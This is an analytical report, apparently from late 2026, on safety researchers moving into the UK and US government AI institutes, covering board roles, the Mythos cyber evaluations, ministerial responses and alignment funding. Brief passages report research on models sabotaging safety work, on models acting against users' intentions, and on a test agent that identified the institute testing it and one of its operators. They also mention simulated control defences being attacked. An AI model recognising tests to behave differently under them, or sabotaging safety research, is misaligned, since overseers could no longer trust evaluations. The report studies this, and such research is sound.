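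That month he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company developing OpenAI's models. He also became an observer on the company's board, able to attend meetings but not vote, and joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices at both organisations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining both boards of directors, but he joined the company's only as an observer.

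Christiano kept his government post on the condition that he recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The second part is important because evaluations of other companies' models could also affect OpenAI. A finding that a rival's new model was dangerous might delay its release, and the tests could give Christiano confidential information about how the model worked.

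These terms greatly reduced what Christiano could do for CAISI. Officials had hired him in 2024 mainly to design and run tests of frontier models, and testing was still the centre's main work. He could still advise on technical guidance or research into safeguards, but he would have to step aside from that too when it concerned OpenAI. The announcement also does not cover how he would handle the information he already had about OpenAI's competitors from more than two years of government work.

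In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz cited Christiano's former job at OpenAI as evidence of close ties between officials and industry. The concern is stronger now that Christiano holds a position there again, although a board seat is different from returning to a research job. The committee oversees the safety of models that CAISI can only ask to test, so he may have more influence over OpenAI's decisions than he had in government. How much influence he has will depend on whether the company's leaders follow the committee's advice when doing so would delay a product.

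### Other departures

It is unclear how many less prominent researchers left. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had "experienced departures" but did not list them, and the centre does not publish turnover figures. Nine months after the dismissals, Benjamin Edelman's NIST staff page still listed him as leading work on AI agents, which supports the report that the dismissals spared technical staff.

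The known departures give a misleading picture of the research team because directors get far more press coverage than the people who run tests. Kelly was a lawyer, Fall was a science administrator, and Burns may never have finished onboarding. Kelly and Christiano took positions at leading AI companies or the nonprofits that control them, unlike the best-known people who left UK AISI. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference could matter to anyone worried about officials later working for the companies they tested.

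### Reporting to the White House

By November 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" was Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

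Critics feared that the administration would alter or suppress findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy in the public interest. Formal independence would not be enough to protect the experts' role, since CAISI was already part of NIST when officials removed Burns and restricted its reports.

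Others argued that working more closely with the president's staff could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is fairly strong. The Commerce Department formally decided to restrict Mythos and Fable, but people the president listened to shaped that decision, and CAISI's results might have mattered more if its staff had worked with them regularly. Britain's institute moved into the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, in July 2026, and it had far more money and influence than CAISI.

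But Britain's institute had a large budget and an established role before that move, while CAISI had no permanent director, a $10 million allocation and an informal reporting arrangement. Without written rules, its researchers would find it harder to refuse if a White House official asked them to soften a finding. They would also have little assurance that the next officials would listen to them.

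## What did the moves achieve, and what did they cost?

UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 are the clearest case of technical staff in government influencing officials. Two days after the institute published its results, British ministers used them in a letter to business leaders, and a regulator followed six days later. The evidence for other achievements is weaker, often because it comes only from people who took part in them. The moves took a few senior people away from technical projects, but UK AISI also produced and funded alignment research.

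Judging a researcher's influence fairly requires knowing what they did, what decision followed, and whether it would probably have happened anyway. The last part is usually guesswork. Credit is also hard to assign because UK AISI tends to publish as an institution and many of its staff had never worked on AI safety before. The alignment researchers who joined it are therefore only partly responsible for its achievements.

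### The Seoul commitments and Inspect

Irving's advice on the wording of the May 2024 Seoul commitments is hard to assess because the only account of it is his own. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says only that the aim was to get the technical details right, and does not say which words he changed.

The companies would almost certainly have signed something without Irving. The wording can still matter, because a vague technical term lets a company claim it has kept a promise when it hasn't. For example, a promise to test a model "before deployment" leaves unclear whether the company must test it before its own staff start using it. Irving may have closed gaps of this kind, but nobody can check without seeing the drafts.

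Inspect, the testing software that the AI Security Institute released in May 2024, is easier to examine because anyone can download it for free. An evaluation needs a set of tasks, a way to run the model on them and a rule for scoring its answers. If two teams write these separately and get different results, they can't easily tell whether the models differ or only the tests do. Shared software removes much of that doubt, which helped when the British and American institutes tested models together later that year.

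Researchers already had other free testing software, including OpenAI's Evals, so they could have managed without Inspect. The institute probably saved them time and made it easier to compare results. That is a useful contribution to the science of testing, but there is no public evidence that a particular policy decision depended on it. The release announcement also doesn't credit any individual mover.

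### What the Mythos tests found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The New York Times.

The AI Security Institute first gave Claude Mythos Preview "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

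Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so the testers also used two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step attack on a company network that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. "Cooling Tower" includes operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

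| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April results | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

In the April tests, Mythos completed an average of 22 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But neither network had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

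Some commentators went further. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, reported a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". The April results did not support that. Mythos failed the only simulation that included industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

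### How officials used the results

On 15 April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Security Minister Dan Jarvis wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, obtain a government-backed security certificate and sign up for official warnings.

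The ministers also wrote that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. The AI Security Institute measures these abilities by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In May, the institute said that in February it had estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months. It added that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had beaten the trend, but that it was too early to know whether progress had permanently sped up.

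The difference between four months and 4.7 is larger than it looks. For a doubling time of *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

- Eight months gives growth of about 2.8 times a year.
- 4.7 months gives about 5.9 times.
- Four months gives eight times.

The ministers may have had a newer estimate that took Mythos into account. Either way, they presented a figure as settled when the institute's researchers treated it as uncertain.

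Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services on 21 April. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) cited the evaluation and told the operators to assess and act on the risks from frontier models. In the letter, Natalie Black, an Ofcom director, described Mythos as "incrementally" more capable at exploiting weaknesses, where the ministers had written "substantially". The letter relied on existing duties, but Ofcom, unlike UK AISI, can enforce them.

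Officials would probably have issued these warnings anyway, though perhaps later. Anthropic had announced that the model was dangerous, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was already advising organisations to prepare for frontier AI. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the recommended precautions were the usual ones. The tests mainly gave ministers independent confirmation. Without them, the government would have had to rely on Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in describing its product as powerful.

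The evidence from abroad is weaker. Kendall told reporters that the evaluation had interested other countries, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), but her department ran the institute. Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026, a year after Jade Leung travelled there to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, a think tank director who had helped organise the visit, told The New York Times about it and called the British institute a template for others. The visit may have helped, though Australia had its own reasons to want such a centre.

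### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the institute's leaders wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks from AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Their main conclusion, which they called "highly uncertain", was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither signatory was an alignment researcher, but the letter's subject was close to alignment.

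They pointed to companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, which had brought recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, much closer in recent months. They also saw no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would work for substantially more capable systems. Irving had moved to the institute in 2024 partly because he thought safety research was progressing too slowly, and the institute was now giving the head of government a similar warning.

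Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and asked the institute to publish it. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also announced several steps:

- He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.
- Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its four aims are human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.
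- UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

Some of this was under way before the letter. Burnham had already told his party's conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and develop a global code, as Breese (2026) reported on 8 October in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. The £500 million mentioned in the announcement for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services also came from a Budget that preceded the letter.

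Burnham had other reasons to speak out. He had talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. A cyberattack, apparently carried out with AI tools, had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. The letter probably affected how he described the danger, since he repeated its conclusion to MPs. It may also have prompted the Cabinet committee, but there is no public evidence of when he decided to create it.

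### Influence without legal force

UK AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had done so, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost early access to every company's models.

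Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said the White House made the request "because they're American companies."

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had since reversed its position (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The disruption was short, but it showed that British testing depended on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies.

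The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Keeping a method of getting bioweapon instructions out of a chatbot private is sensible, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging most of what the institute achieves. Irving writes that much of its influence happens behind the scenes and adds, "I assure you it is happening". He was well placed to know, but he was also recruiting for the institute.

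A tester without legal powers can still change decisions if its findings reach someone with the power or motive to act. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. This is a stronger case than the Seoul wording because the changes followed from specific findings. OpenAI might have found some of the weaknesses itself, but probably not all of them in time.

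The argument is strongest when a company already wants to fix the problem. Repairing a safeguard costs a company much less than abandoning a model or delaying it for months, and none of the public cases described here shows the institute persuading a company to do either of those. Legal powers matter most when acting on a safety finding would be expensive.

### The cost to technical research

Irving and Paul Christiano each spent a little over two years in government, and David Krueger spent six months, for a total of about five years of senior researchers' time. If the field averaged 500 technical researchers over two and a half years, they did about 1,250 years of work, so the loss was about 0.4% of the field's research time. Even if each of the three did as much as ten ordinary researchers, the loss would be equivalent to about 4%.

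Less prominent movers could add much more lost research time. If 100 people, a number within the rough range estimated earlier, each left research for a year and a half, that would be 150 years of work, or 12% of the total. But this counts every government job as time away from research, and many people at UK AISI kept doing research.

Averages also hide losses to individual projects. An idea can stall when the person who understands it best leaves, even if the field barely shrinks. There is little public evidence that this happened, and Christiano's Alignment Research Center continued its theoretical work after he left. No one can know what he or Irving would have discovered if they had stayed in their old jobs.

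Irving's specialist work fell from about 80% of his technical advising to 20% while he was at UK AISI. If the fall was steady, he split his advising time over that period about equally between specialist work and broader advice. The broader advice included helping the institute's other research teams, so not all of that time went to administration. No one has published a count of the hours that movers spend on meetings, vetting and paperwork.

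The pay cut mainly affects the person who moves, but it also hurts the institute if people leave sooner because of it. The risk of political dismissal seems greater in the United States than in the United Kingdom. The White House reportedly forced Collin Burns out within days of choosing him to run CAISI. A researcher who resigned from a company to take such a post could lose both jobs within a week. No comparable case is publicly known at UK AISI, where technical staff kept their posts through changes of government.

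Some people also leave government for jobs outside safety research. Herbie Bradley, a Cambridge PhD student who helped set up the British institute, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco, according to CEPA. Whether his move hurts safety depends on what the start-up does. Bradley credits the institute's success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented staff, but doubts that any single outside tester could set global standards.

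### Alignment research paid for by government

Researchers in government posts produced alignment research as well as advice. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research and on when and why models act against users' intentions. In a third study, its researchers put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent worked out the institute's name, guessed the identity of one of the people operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This matters for alignment because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

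The institute also worked on control. No AI company had control measures in place when it began, according to *Reflections on AISI*, so its researchers had to simulate the defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that monitor their models' activity. Irving welcomes this but does not claim that the institute caused it.

UK AISI's largest contribution to outside research may be the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had awarded grants to about 60 projects in eight countries. Dividing the whole fund among those projects would give each about £450,000, but the actual average was lower because the institute was also planning a second round.

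Irving was one of the institute's senior scientists when it created the fund, and a single researcher at a company could hardly have paid for 60 projects. The fund is therefore strong evidence that his move did not only take away from alignment research. But some of the money came from charities and AI companies, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, and some of these funders might have paid for similar research anyway. It is also too early to know how many of the projects will produce something useful, and grants cannot replace the access to new models that some researchers gave up.

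### Did the policy window close and reopen?

Irving says the room for useful government action "went down and then back up", like the line in a graph of a story's plot. He doesn't give dates, but the low point best fits 2025. Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's AI order that January, and the US and UK both dropped "Safety" from their institutes' names within the next few months.

Even then, some opportunity remained in Britain, where the institute kept its funding and launched the Alignment Project. More changed in 2026, when Mythos gave officials a specific danger to respond to, the US government signed new testing agreements with AI companies, and Burnham made AI a priority for the G20. That June, the American order to stop publishing model reviews set back researchers who wanted to inform the public, but it also suggested that officials now took the results seriously.

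The contrary view is that politicians became more willing to talk about AI but not much more willing to regulate it. In September 2026 more than 70 members of the British parliament asked Burnham to support a bill to ban superintelligence, and the government said this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned it. He said the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese reported that the lawyer John Buyers thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the material's owners, which is different from being forbidden to train the model.

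Both views fit the evidence if governments had become open to some kinds of action but not others. By late 2026, a technical researcher had a good chance of getting ministers to listen, fund more testing or raise an issue with other countries, but still looked much less likely to obtain binding limits on AI companies. Burnham responded to the November letter by asking the companies to be transparent and work with the institute, and promised to pass only one bill, on cyber security.
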